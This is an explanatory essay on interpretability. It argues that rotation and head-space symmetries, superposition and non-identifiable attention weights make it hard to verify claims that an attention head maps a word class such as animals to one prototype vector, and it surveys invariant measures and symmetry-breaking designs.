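# Rotation symmetry and superposition as obstacles to verifying what an attention head means

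## What an attention head computes and what the prototype claim says

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. At each word of a text, it selects earlier words and copies information from them. Large models contain thousands of heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs, often sum up a head's role in a short phrase. One such description, the prototype claim, is that the head turns every word of a class into the same typical vector, so that "cat", "horse" and "otter" all become roughly "animal". Testing this claim requires an exact account of what a head computes.

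### From a token to a head's output

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position and that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head works in far fewer, often 64 or 128.

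Write $x_j$ for the residual stream vector at position $j$. A head has four weight matrices, and it uses them as follows.

1. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the current position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at every position up to and including that one.
2. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each position. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, turns them into attention weights $A_{ij}$.
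3. It computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position and takes the average of the values, weighted by $A_{ij}$.
4. It multiplies that average by $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

Put together, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The score for a pair of positions is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, so the four matrices only ever act in two products. $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which sets how strongly one position attends to another. $W_O W_V$, or $W_{OV}$ for short, is the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes when it attends to a position. (Real models also have bias terms and normalise the stream before each layer. Elhage and colleagues set both aside, since up to a variable scaling factor they can fold them into the neighbouring matrices.)

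The two circuits are separable. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all the attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens. The separation can also cause errors. If a one-layer model uses a single head to make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it writes depends only on "keep". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the heads they examined.

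The useful quantity for the prototype claim is the contribution of one attended token, $f(t) = W_{OV}\, x_t$. The head's output is a weighted average of these contributions. In the first layer, $x_t$ is little more than the embedding of $t$ plus some information about its position. In later layers, it also depends on the preceding text, so the same word can have a different value of $f$ in each context. Any statement about the value of $f$ for a word therefore needs to specify which contexts it covers.

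In a simple enough model, $f$ can be written down completely. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) does this for the first attention layer of a transformer trained on walks over a grid. Each token's contribution is almost exactly the sum of a constant, a code for the token and a code for its position; interaction between token and position accounts for less than 0.002% of the variance. Attention is almost uniform, so the head outputs the average token code plus the average position code. The token part of that average is a linear image of the walker's coordinates divided by the number of steps. The walker's location, which is the quantity a researcher would want to name, is therefore encoded in the average over the whole path and not in any single token's vector, so a description of the head in terms of single words could miss it.

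### Where the word "prototype" comes from

"Prototype" is a term from psychology. Eleanor Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization*, defines a category's prototypes as its clearest cases, as people judge them. For example, people judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) used six experiments to test the hypothesis that the most prototypical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with other categories. Prototypical members also tend to lie near the category's mean on attributes with a scale, such as size, which makes it tempting to apply the idea to vectors.

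Rosch warned against this kind of step. For natural categories, she writes, "the prototype" is "a convenient grammatical fiction", since the data consist of judgments of degree. In her view, facts about typicality constrain theories of mental representation but are not themselves such a theory. The claim about attention heads is stronger on both points, since it holds that each class has one vector and that the network computes it. It also leaves out the differences in typicality that prompted the theory. If "robin" and "penguin" yield the same output, a later layer cannot use that output to determine which is the more typical bird.

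Felix Hill connected Rosch's idea to transformers in *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (2024), an essay for linguists. He proposes that a word's embedding reflects its prototypical meaning, and describes attention as merging that word's meaning with the prototypical meanings of the words around it. In this account, each word has its own prototype. The model uses the embedding of "cat" only when "cat" occurs, and Hill's argument does not require "cat" and "dog" to share a vector. He reports no experiment and offers the general success of transformers as his evidence.

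*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how a model reassembles a word from its pieces, and measures how strongly the heads involved write towards the word's own embedding. It uses activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activation with its value from another input to see how the output changes. Patching the whole output of one early attention layer closed 53% of the gap between the two cases, and patching just three of its heads closed 39%. Almost all of the effect came through the values, and patching queries, keys or attention weights changed almost nothing. The three heads wrote only weakly in the direction of the word's canonical embedding, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.053 against −0.01 for the other heads. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical model width, two random directions usually have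 a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero.) These heads do write towards the embedding, and how strongly they do so correlates moderately with whether the model succeeds in reassembling the word, but most of what they write points in other directions.

Giles Thomas's blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 13* (2025) explains attention through an imaginary head that matches articles to nouns in "the fat cat sat on the mat". The head's keys reduce each "the" to little more than "an article at position 1" or "an article at position 6". The query for "mat" amounts to "some article, probably just before me", so "mat" attends strongly to the second "the" and slightly to the first. Thomas expects real heads to learn something "weird and abstract" with no relation to grammar. He also simplifies only the keys and queries, and writes that the space of values "can be as rich as we like".

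Claims about what heads write also appear in current research, in a more guarded form. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) studies "concept induction heads" in Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta. These heads copy the rough meaning of an earlier word, while other heads copy the exact token. The study sums the OV circuits of the top-ranked concept heads into one matrix, which it uses as a lens. Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix is supposed to extract the word's meaning. But even a rough meaning of "otter" is still a meaning of that particular word, so the lens would work just as well if every animal kept a distinct vector.

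### The claim in formal terms

Neither Hill nor Thomas, then, asserts that a head writes one vector for a whole class. Stated for a class $c$, that claim says there is a vector $p_c$ such that

$$f(t) \approx p_c \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ in } c,$$

where "approximately" means that the differences within the class are small next to the distances between $p_c$ and the corresponding vectors of other classes. This is the output version.

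In the key version, every token of the class receives nearly the same attention score from any given position, so $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_t$ hardly changes as $t$ runs over $c$. A matching statement holds for queries when all tokens of a class, such as the nouns in Thomas's example, attend to the same kind of token. The output and key versions are logically independent. A head could attend to all animals equally but copy which animal it found, or it could attend to "otter" far more than to "cat" but write the same vector for both. An attention map with high weights on every animal in a paragraph is therefore no evidence about what the head writes.

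In principle, a head can merge a large class of tokens. The output version requires $W_{OV}(x_t - x_{t'}) \approx 0$ for every pair of tokens in the class, so the OV circuit must cancel the differences between them. In GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019), the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64, so every head discards at least 704 dimensions of what it reads. Two hundred animal words differ from one another in at most 199 independent directions, so a head could discard all of those directions and merge the words exactly.

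Whether training produces such heads is a separate question. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 10 of 12 heads mainly copied, as measured by a summary statistic. Attending to a token made that token, and to a lesser extent similar ones, more likely to come next. Copying is the opposite of merging because it needs outputs that differ from word to word. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that pick up a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. A head that carried only plurality would give "cats" and "tables" nearly the same output. That would be real merging, but over a grammatical class with no obvious typical member.

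When someone says that a head "maps animals to a prototype", four separate assertions are bundled together:

- Merging: the head's outputs for the tokens of the class nearly coincide.
- Label: the shared vector means what its label says.
- Exclusivity: the head does nothing else.
- Use: later layers use the vector in that sense.

Merging can hold even when the label is wrong. If a researcher tests only animals and furniture and finds two tight clusters, the first may stand for "animal", "living thing", or "noun that can be the subject of *ate*". The researcher can't tell which without also testing plants and people. Exclusivity is a claim about all inputs, so a test on animal words cannot establish it. Use depends on the rest of the network, because the vector may have no effect on later layers, or may affect them through a component unrelated to animals.

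The label is also ambiguous, because "typical animal" could refer to the mean of the class, the vector for the word "animal", or the vector for whichever animal people find most typical. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, give a reason to distinguish these. They digitised three classic data sets, two of them Rosch's, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the embeddings and hidden states of more than 40 language models. Clustering the vectors recovered the human categories fairly well. Adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, was about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. But the similarity between an item's vector and the vector of its category name ("robin" and "bird") correlated only weakly with human typicality ratings, below 0.2 for most models, and the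 layers that separated categories best did worse on typicality than the input embeddings. The test is limited because it used the category's name as the reference point, and the vector for "bird" need not be the mean of the bird words. It also examined whole embeddings and hidden states, so it does not establish what any one head writes.

*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) gives similar evidence. It compared the exemplar that people produced most readily for a category with the one they produced least readily, and tested which of the two a model picked as more natural in a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y". Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and Llama-3.2-3B picked the more readily produced exemplar between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on how far apart the two exemplars were for people.

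### Why a class average proves nothing

Any set of vectors has an average. A researcher who averages a head's outputs over thirty animal words gets a vector, and would have got one just as easily from thirty words drawn out of a hat. The linearity of the OV circuit makes this worse. Write each input as its class mean plus a deviation, $x_t = \mu_c + \delta_t$. Then

$$f(t) = W_{OV}\,\mu_c + W_{OV}\,\delta_t ,$$

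and since the deviations average to zero, the mean output is $W_{OV}\,\mu_c$ for every class and every head. All the evidence about merging lies in the other term, the scatter that survives the OV circuit.

To measure it, take $N$ tokens in several classes, let $n_c$ be the size of class $c$ and $p_c$ its mean output, and let $\bar p$ be the mean output over all tokens. The variance within classes and the variance between them are

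$$V_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{t \in c} \lVert f(t) - p_c \rVert^2, \qquad V_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c \lVert p_c - \bar p \rVert^2,$$

and the variance ratio is $R = V_W / V_B$. Exact merging gives $R = 0$, provided the class means differ.

Six invented outputs in two dimensions illustrate how $R$ behaves: cat (4, 1), horse (4, 0), dog (4, −1), table (−4, 1), lamp (−4, 0) and chair (−4, −1). Grouped as animals and furniture, they have class means at (4, 0) and (−4, 0), a within-class variance of 0.67 and a between-class variance of 16, so $R$ is about 0.04. If cat, dog and table are instead grouped against horse, lamp and chair, the classes are meaningless but still have averages, and $R$ is about 7.8.

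The ratio comes from work on neural collapse, a regularity that Papyan and colleagues discovered in 2020 in image classifiers and similar networks late in training. In one part of neural collapse, as *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) states, the distance between each example's feature vector and its class mean approaches zero. This is merging in the strict sense, but the circumstances are special because the training labels define the classes and the loss rewards the network for separating them. A language model receives no label that groups "cat" with "dog", and keeping them distinct can help it predict the next word, since "barked" is likely to follow only one of them.

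Researchers in that field use several versions of the measure, and the choice matters here. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) replaces the two variances with covariance matrices and computes $\frac{1}{K}\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})$ for $K$ classes, which is related to Fisher's classical ratio. The pseudo-inverse $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ ignores every direction in which the class means do not differ. In the six-word example, the class means differ only along the first axis and cat and dog differ only along the second, so the matrix version is exactly zero even though cat and dog are two units apart. Ignoring this scatter is reasonable for a classifier, because the scatter never causes confusion between classes, but a test of the prototype claim has to detect it. The plain ratio of squared distances is therefore the safer choice. *Quantifying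 the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) lists it as an alternative that disregards the structure of the covariance. It still pools all the classes, so one distant class can make the rest look merged. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which looks for neural collapse in language models, compares classes two at a time, which would show whether a head separates animals from plants or only from verbs.

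The value of $R$ for a head's outputs should also be compared with $R$ for its input vectors, because only a clear drop between them shows that this head does the merging. Shuffled labels are a weaker baseline. For $N$ tokens in $K$ classes, they give a ratio of around $(N-K)/(K-1)$, or 31 for a set the size of the one Shani and colleagues used. A head's outputs can easily have a lower ratio than that, since the input embeddings already cluster by category before any head has acted on them, and a head with random weights would leave the ratio roughly unchanged. Even a very small ratio doesn't prove that the identity of the word is gone, because a later layer can amplify a small difference.

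### Features, superposition and polysemanticity

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. If "animal" and "plural" are features with directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, the vector for "cats" contains some amount of $u_1$ plus some amount of $u_2$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer three working definitions of "feature" in *Toy Models of Superposition* but commit to none of them, so calling something an "animal feature" already involves some theoretical assumptions.

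Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. "Toy Models of Superposition" introduces it with a small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features are often active together, the network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. When each is rarely active, it can store more than two by letting them overlap. All five can be represented as arrows spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Switching one feature fully on then makes each of its neighbours appear to be on at about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and this false reading is called interference. A negative bias followed by a cut-off at zero can filter out small amounts of interference. As long as few features are active at once, the benefit of storing more features outweighs the harm from interference.

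Polysemanticity is the observation that one unit responds to several unrelated things. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on both poetry and dice, and it treats superposition as one possible explanation among several. A head can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a head with 64 dimensions uses eight of them to carry names and another eight, at right angles to the first, to carry dates. The two roles are unrelated but don't interfere, and a suitable choice of axes separates them cleanly. Under superposition, no choice of axes can do this, because there are more features than axes. Superposition can also occur across heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) calls this attention superposition and hypothesises that the natural units of attention may each be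 spread over several heads, in which case describing a single head means describing the wrong unit.

Rotation symmetry makes the label hard to verify. Rotating the residual stream and counter-rotating the weights changes every coordinate of $p_c$ but not what the model computes, so the coordinates alone cannot determine what $p_c$ means. The merging is unaffected because rotation preserves the distances between outputs. Superposition makes exclusivity and use hard to verify, because a vector that points towards "animal" can overlap with other features that the same head carries, and a later layer may be responding to one of those.

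## Rewriting a head's keys and queries without changing the model

Each attention head's keys, queries and values lie in a small space of their own. A researcher can stretch or shear that space without changing what the model computes, provided that the neighbouring weights are adjusted to compensate. Unlike a rotation of the residual stream, this head-space symmetry changes the distances between vectors. It doesn't affect the output version of the prototype claim, but it undermines the most natural evidence for the key version, which is that the keys of "cat" and "dog" lie close together.

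### The algebra

Take any invertible matrix $A$ that acts on the head's space. Replace $W_K$ with $A W_K$ and $W_Q$ with $A^{-\top} W_Q$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. Every key $k$ becomes $Ak$, every query $q$ becomes $A^{-\top}q$, and their dot product is

$$(A^{-\top} q)^\top (A k) = q^\top A^{-1} A\, k = q^\top k .$$

The scores stay the same, and so do the attention weights and everything downstream. The same kind of change works for values and outputs, using another invertible matrix $B$. If $W_V$ becomes $B W_V$ and $W_O$ becomes $W_O B^{-1}$, every value changes, but the product $W_O B^{-1} B W_V$ is still $W_O W_V$, so the head's output stays the same. Any bias vectors transform along with their matrices.

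Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, proves both statements and counts the redundancy. In a head with $D$ dimensions, $A$ and $B$ each have $D^2$ free entries. GPT-2 small has 144 heads of 64 dimensions each, so about 1.2 million directions are redundant in a model with 124 million parameters. Morrow is interested in efficiency. With $H$ heads of the conventional size, the redundant share of a layer's attention weights is $1/(2H)$, which is half for a single full-width head and about 4% for the 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small. Although this share is small, it covers exactly the coordinates that researchers plot.

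### Cat and dog

Suppose a head has only two dimensions, with keys (1, 0.1) for "cat" and (1, −0.1) for "dog". Their cosine similarity is 0.98, and a researcher would readily report that the two animals share a key prototype. If $A$ stretches the second axis of the keys tenfold, its inverse transpose shrinks the same axis of the queries tenfold.

| | Original | Stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Key for "cat" | (1, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
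| Key for "dog" | (1, −0.1) | (1, −1) |
| Cosine between the keys | 0.98 | 0 |
| A query | (2, 1) | (2, 0.1) |
| Score for "cat" | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Score for "dog" | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The claim "cat and dog share a key prototype" is true only in the left column, even though both columns describe the same head and no test of the model's behaviour could tell them apart.

Models with a key bias, such as GPT-2, allow an even simpler change, which is to add one constant vector to all keys. This shifts every score for a given query by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. Morrow proves that the key bias has no effect, and found in training runs that its gradient was numerically zero under every optimiser tried. A researcher can therefore subtract (1, 0) from both keys in the left column, which turns them into (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), with a cosine of −1. The scores are now 0.1 and −0.1, but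 if these are the only two tokens, the head still divides its attention 55 to 45.

The evidence that training chooses sensible coordinates for a head's keys and queries is poor. Morrow shows that under idealised gradient descent with tiny steps, the matrix $W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top$ never changes, so the random initial weights determine the imbalance between queries and keys. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, does not conserve this matrix. When Morrow trained a tiny model on Shakespeare, AdamW's updates drifted into the redundant directions, most of all in the earliest layer. Resetting every head to balanced coordinates every 200 steps removed the drift and did not change the overall loss. This was a single representative run, but it fits the theory that the stretch of a head's space depends on the seed and the optimiser and does not improve the model.

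### A distance between keys that survives

The scores survive every choice of $A$, as do the QK and OV products and anything computed from them. For the key version of the prototype claim, what matters is how differently the head scores two tokens over the queries it really issues. The measure that follows is the text's own derivation and not a published result. For two keys $k$ and $k'$, define

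$$d^2(k,k') = \mathbb{E}_q\big[(q^\top k - q^\top k')^2\big] = (k-k')^\top M\, (k-k'), \qquad M = \mathbb{E}_q\big[q q^\top\big],$$

where the average runs over the head's queries on a sample of text. Under the head-space symmetry, $k-k'$ becomes $A(k-k')$ and $M$ becomes $A^{-\top} M A^{-1}$, so the new value is

$$(k-k')^\top A^\top A^{-\top} M A^{-1} A\, (k-k') = (k-k')^\top M\, (k-k').$$

The measure is invariant. A constant added to all keys also cancels, because only the difference between keys enters.

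The softmax supplies a natural unit. A score gap of $\delta$ multiplies the ratio between two tokens' attention weights by $e^{\delta}$, so a gap of 0.2 makes one weight about 1.2 times the other, and a gap of 6 makes it about 400 times the other. (Real models divide scores by $\sqrt{D}$ before the softmax, so $d$ should use the divided scores.)

Unlike the cosine between two keys, $d$ depends on the head's queries. If "table" has the key (−1, 0) in the original coordinates, and the head's queries are half (2, 1) and half (2, −1), then $d$ is 0.2 between "cat" and "dog" and 4.0 between "cat" and "table", so this head treats the animals alike. If the queries are instead half (2, 30) and half (2, −30), $d$ is 6 between "cat" and "dog" but only 5 between "cat" and "table", even though the cosine between the animals' keys is still 0.98.

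Heads with identical keys and different queries are common. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys to save memory. Llama-2-70B, according to Morrow, has 64 heads and 8 key groups in a layer, so eight heads compare their own queries with the same keys. One of these heads could score "cat" and "dog" alike while another separates them sharply, so a key prototype in such a model cannot be a property of the keys alone.

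The measure depends on the text sample, and an average can hide a rare kind of query that scores cats and dogs differently, so the full spread of score gaps is also worth checking. The measure also needs comparison tokens from outside the class, for the same reason that the variance ratio $R$ for outputs does.

The head-space symmetry does not change that ratio if the researcher computes it on the head's outputs $f(t)$, but can change it on the value vectors. If the six invented outputs for animals and furniture had been values, stretching the second axis tenfold would have raised $R$ from 0.04 to 4.2, and a clear case of merging would have looked like no merging.

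"Invariant" here means invariant under the known symmetries. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that nobody has proved these are the only symmetries of deep networks with softmax attention. A proof exists for models with a single head per layer and no softmax. If an undiscovered symmetry let two models compute the same function with different scores, $d$ would differ between them.

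### Plots and query-key cosines

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to plot a head's keys. Its first axis is the direction in which the points vary most, and a stretch can change that direction. With the keys for "cat", "dog" and "table" above, the first component separates the animals from the table. Stretching the second axis twentyfold gives an equally correct plot of the same head, but the first component now puts "cat" and "dog" at opposite ends with "table" in the middle.

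The cosine between a query and a key can also change when the model does not, although their dot product stays the same. In the worked example, the tenfold stretch lowers the cosine between the query and the key for "cat" from 0.93 to 0.74, while the score stays at 2.1. The score is the cosine times the lengths of the two vectors, and the stretch changes these factors without changing their product. Pure rotations of the head's space would leave plots and cosines intact, so only stretching and shearing cause the problem.

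A researcher can remove the ambiguity by adopting a convention, such as Morrow's balanced coordinates, in which $W_Q W_Q^\top$ and $W_K W_K^\top$ are equal. This fixes all cosines, so two laboratories would get the same number for the same head. That number would still describe the weights, and the distances it measures may not matter for the queries the model produces.

### Position encoding and normalisation

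Many language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which restricts the freedom considerably. It groups the head's dimensions into planes and rotates each query and key in every plane by an angle proportional to its position, faster in some planes than in others. The score then depends on the distance $\Delta$ between the two positions through a rotation matrix $R(\Delta)$:

$$q^\top R(\Delta)\, k .$$

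A matrix $A$ leaves all these scores unchanged only if it commutes with every $R(\Delta)$. Such a matrix can only rotate and uniformly scale each plane, so it has one rotation angle and one scale factor per plane. For a head with 64 dimensions, which has 32 planes, this leaves 64 free numbers in $A$, down from 4,096.

If the two axes of the cat and dog example form one RoPE plane, stretching only the second is no longer allowed. But the same problem arises in four dimensions. Let the keys be (1, 0, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0, −0.1, 0), with the first two numbers in one plane and the last two in another. Scaling the second plane tenfold is allowed, and it again takes the cosine from 0.98 to 0. Adding a constant vector to all keys is no longer allowed, because RoPE rotates that vector by a different angle at each position, so its effect doesn't cancel. A fair comparison of "cat" and "dog" in such a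 model should put both words at the same distance from the query.

Query-key normalisation, which some newer models add, restricts the possible rewrites further. It rescales every query and key to a fixed length before taking the dot product. A stretch would change different vectors' lengths by different factors, so apart from a change of overall scale, only rotations remain. These leave the cosine between two normalised keys unchanged, and that cosine limits how far the keys' scores can differ. Two keys of length 1 with a cosine of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, so their scores for any query differ by at most 0.2 times the query's length. The usual implementation weakens this a little because it multiplies each axis of the normalised vectors by a learned gain. Moving a factor from the key's gain to the query's stretches the keys without changing the scores. Researchers should therefore measure the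 cosine before the gain is applied, though a large gain can still increase the distance between two close keys.

Neither device touches the freedom between values and outputs.

### Attention maps

Attention weights depend only on the scores, so the head-space symmetry cannot alter them. But Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that for long inputs, many different sets of attention weights produce the same head output. The output at one position is a weighted sum of one vector per attended token, and those vectors span at most $D$ dimensions. Once the number of tokens exceeds $D+1$, the weights can in general change without changing the output, while all staying positive and still summing to one.

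Different attention weights can give the same output. For example, if four tokens in a two-dimensional head have values (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), then the weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and the weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 both give an output of zero. With 512 tokens and a 64-dimensional head, there are at least 447 independent ways to shift the weights without changing the output.

Brunner and colleagues then took BERT, a Google language model, and removed the part of its attention weights that has no effect on the output. They call the remainder effective attention. It equalled the raw weights for inputs of up to 64 tokens, but its correlation with them fell as inputs grew to 128 tokens. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks on the token that separates sentences, and this peak disappeared in effective attention.

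In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out a gap in the 2019 proof. The head has to produce any alternative weights from its own queries and keys, whose size limits the score matrices it can form, so it cannot produce many of the alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than the proof implied, though still not always unique.

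If a head writes the same vector for "cat" and "dog", moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the head's output. So the better the output version of the prototype claim holds, the less an attention map over animal words shows about what the head passes on.

### Measuring heads by invariants

Two studies from 2026 build measures of heads that the symmetry cannot disturb. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how far RoPE can change a head's scores. Write $G = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the QK circuit and $P(\Delta) = W_Q^\top [R(\Delta) - I] W_K$ for the part that position adds. Bento's $\rho$ compares their sizes:

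$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert P(\Delta)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert G\rVert_F^2}, \qquad \mathcal{D} = \{1, 2, 4, 8, \dots\},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and the distances run up to the model's context length. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's scores do not depend on distance at any of the sampled values.

Bento tested whether $\rho$ identifies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After "A B … A", an induction head attends to the earlier B and predicts it. Bento scored every head on repeated random sequences and compared the scores with $\rho$, which can be computed without any text.

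| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | The ten strongest induction heads lie within |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | the lowest 14% by ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | the lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | the lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | the lowest 30% |

Induction requires matching content wherever it occurs, so a low $\rho$ is to be expected. Bento concludes that a low value is necessary for induction but not sufficient, and stresses that $\rho$ measures how much a head could use position, since a head with a high $\rho$ may still not use it. Adding a constant to all of one query's scores also changes $\rho$, even though it leaves attention unchanged. Bento expects weight decay, which penalises large weights in training, to keep such constants small. The score distance $d$ avoids the problem by using differences. Because $\rho$ is computed from the weights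 alone, it treats all directions of the residual stream alike, including directions that animal words never occupy. It can separate heads that track position from heads that match content, but it does not identify which content they match.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) proposes comparing two heads with the projection kernel. Each of a head's weight matrices reads from or writes to a subspace of the residual stream, which has 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small. Let the columns of $U$ and $U'$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces. The kernel is $\lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the subspaces. In GPT-2 small, it is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 64 for identical ones, and two random subspaces of the 768-dimensional residual stream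 would score about 5.3. Multiplying $W_K$ by $A$ does not change the subspace it reads from, so the kernel stays the same.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compare the projection kernel with the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which divides the size of the product of two heads' circuits by the sizes of the circuits. They criticise the score for changing when one inserts a matrix and its inverse between the heads. This criticism has limited force, because inserting the matrix amounts to stretching the residual stream, which would also change the projection kernel and which the normalisation layers of a real model rule out. The score uses only QK and OV products, so the head-space symmetry and rotations of the residual stream don't change it. Their stronger criticism is that the composition score gives most weight to the few directions that a circuit amplifies most, and can miss a broad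 overlap.

In a two-layer attention-only model, the kernel was large for both pairs that link the two main previous-token heads (which attend to the word just before) to the main induction head, but the composition score was large for only one. The two measures agreed closely over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89, but the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% of either measure. Researchers mostly look at the top-ranked pairs, so what they find depends on which measure they use.

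A high kernel value is a useful precondition for a description such as "later layers use this head's animal vector". It shows that a later head reads much of the space that this head writes to. It does not show that "cat" and "dog" have the same vector in that space, because a subspace can contain the differences between animals as well as what they have in common.

### Fixing the coordinates by design

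One can also build a model with less freedom instead of looking for invariants. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, add unlearned biases to each head's queries and values. They draw new random biases around a fixed mean for every training batch, and use the mean after training. The mean query bias $b_Q$ is 0.5 on all 64 axes. It multiplies the unnormalised attention to a token with key $k$ by $e^{k \cdot b_Q}$, whatever the current word is, so the model can promote or suppress a class of tokens by turning their keys towards or away from a known direction.

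The team trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 on 500 million tokens. They mainly aimed to help simple optimisers, and the results varied. With Energy Conserving Descent, an experimental physics-inspired optimiser, the best validation loss of two seeds fell from 3.93 to 3.35. With AdamW, it rose from 3.38 to 3.53. The gain for Energy Conserving Descent shrank to about 0.03 with a more common activation function.

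The models used the known direction. For each head, the team ranked the vocabulary by the cosine between a token's key and $b_Q$. The highest cosine averaged 0.73, compared with 0.49 in models without the biases. Random keys would be expected to reach at most about 0.58. In one first-layer head, the highest-ranked tokens were "Considering", "Given", "Born" and "Overall", and the lowest were word fragments such as "oll" and "rim". All 12 models trained with Energy Conserving Descent promoted words that start sentences.

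Comparing keys with the query bias $b_Q$ improves on an ordinary plot of keys, because the product $k \cdot b_Q$ is a contribution to the score and so stays the same when the keys and queries are rewritten without changing the model. The reported cosine, however, can change. After training, only the mean bias remains, and a matrix $A$ that leaves that vector unchanged can still lengthen a key in other directions and so lower its cosine with $b_Q$. The bias is also limited as a prototype because it gives each token only one number. "Given" and "Considering" may get the same number even if the head treats them differently in every other way. People still choose the label "sentence starter" by sorting the top tokens into categories, as they would without the bias.

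*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with 32 learned vectors in each layer, called prototypes. The layer takes the dot product of each token's vector with every prototype, and a softmax over the prototypes sets how much of the token enters each of 32 channels. Each channel keeps a running average of what has entered it, with its own rate of forgetting, and later positions read from the channels by a similar comparison. Prototypes and tokens share the residual stream's space at the point of entry, so there is no pair of matrices in which one can be stretched and the other shrunk to cancel it. The only change that still leaves the model the same is a rotation of the whole stream, including the prototypes.

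The design determines which vector a researcher should look at, but it does not make the prototype claim true by construction. The channel receives a linear map of the token's own vector, so "cat" and "dog" can go to the same channel and still contribute different things. The prototype determines where a token goes, which is similar to the key version of the claim, but the design does not settle the output version.

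The meaning of a prototype is still open to interpretation. Yordanov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the ten text sequences that most activated each prototype and asked it to name a theme and rate how distinct the theme was from 1 to 10. Prototypes averaged 6.5, compared with 5.0 for heads of a comparable ordinary transformer, 3.2 for a null baseline, and 5.9 for features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split a model's activations into a few recognisable directions. But GPT-5.1 also counted an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype, so the typical prototype is polysemantic even in a model designed to avoid this. The prototype model also predicts text worse than the ordinary transformer, with a perplexity (lower is better) of 29.5 against 25.8.

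Interventions give the labels some support. Disrupting a prototype labelled "female" lowered the probability of "women" by up to 16.6% in sentences where that word was likely, but only by 3.1% on average, and disrupting a control prototype had almost no effect. Disrupting a prototype that Yordanov and colleagues describe as partly "male" raised the probability of "women" by up to 17%. They advise treating all such labels as approximations. The last result fits more than one label, because a prototype whose disruption makes "women" more likely could represent men, or any subject matter in which the training text rarely mentions women.

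## Experiments on whether trained models have preferred coordinates

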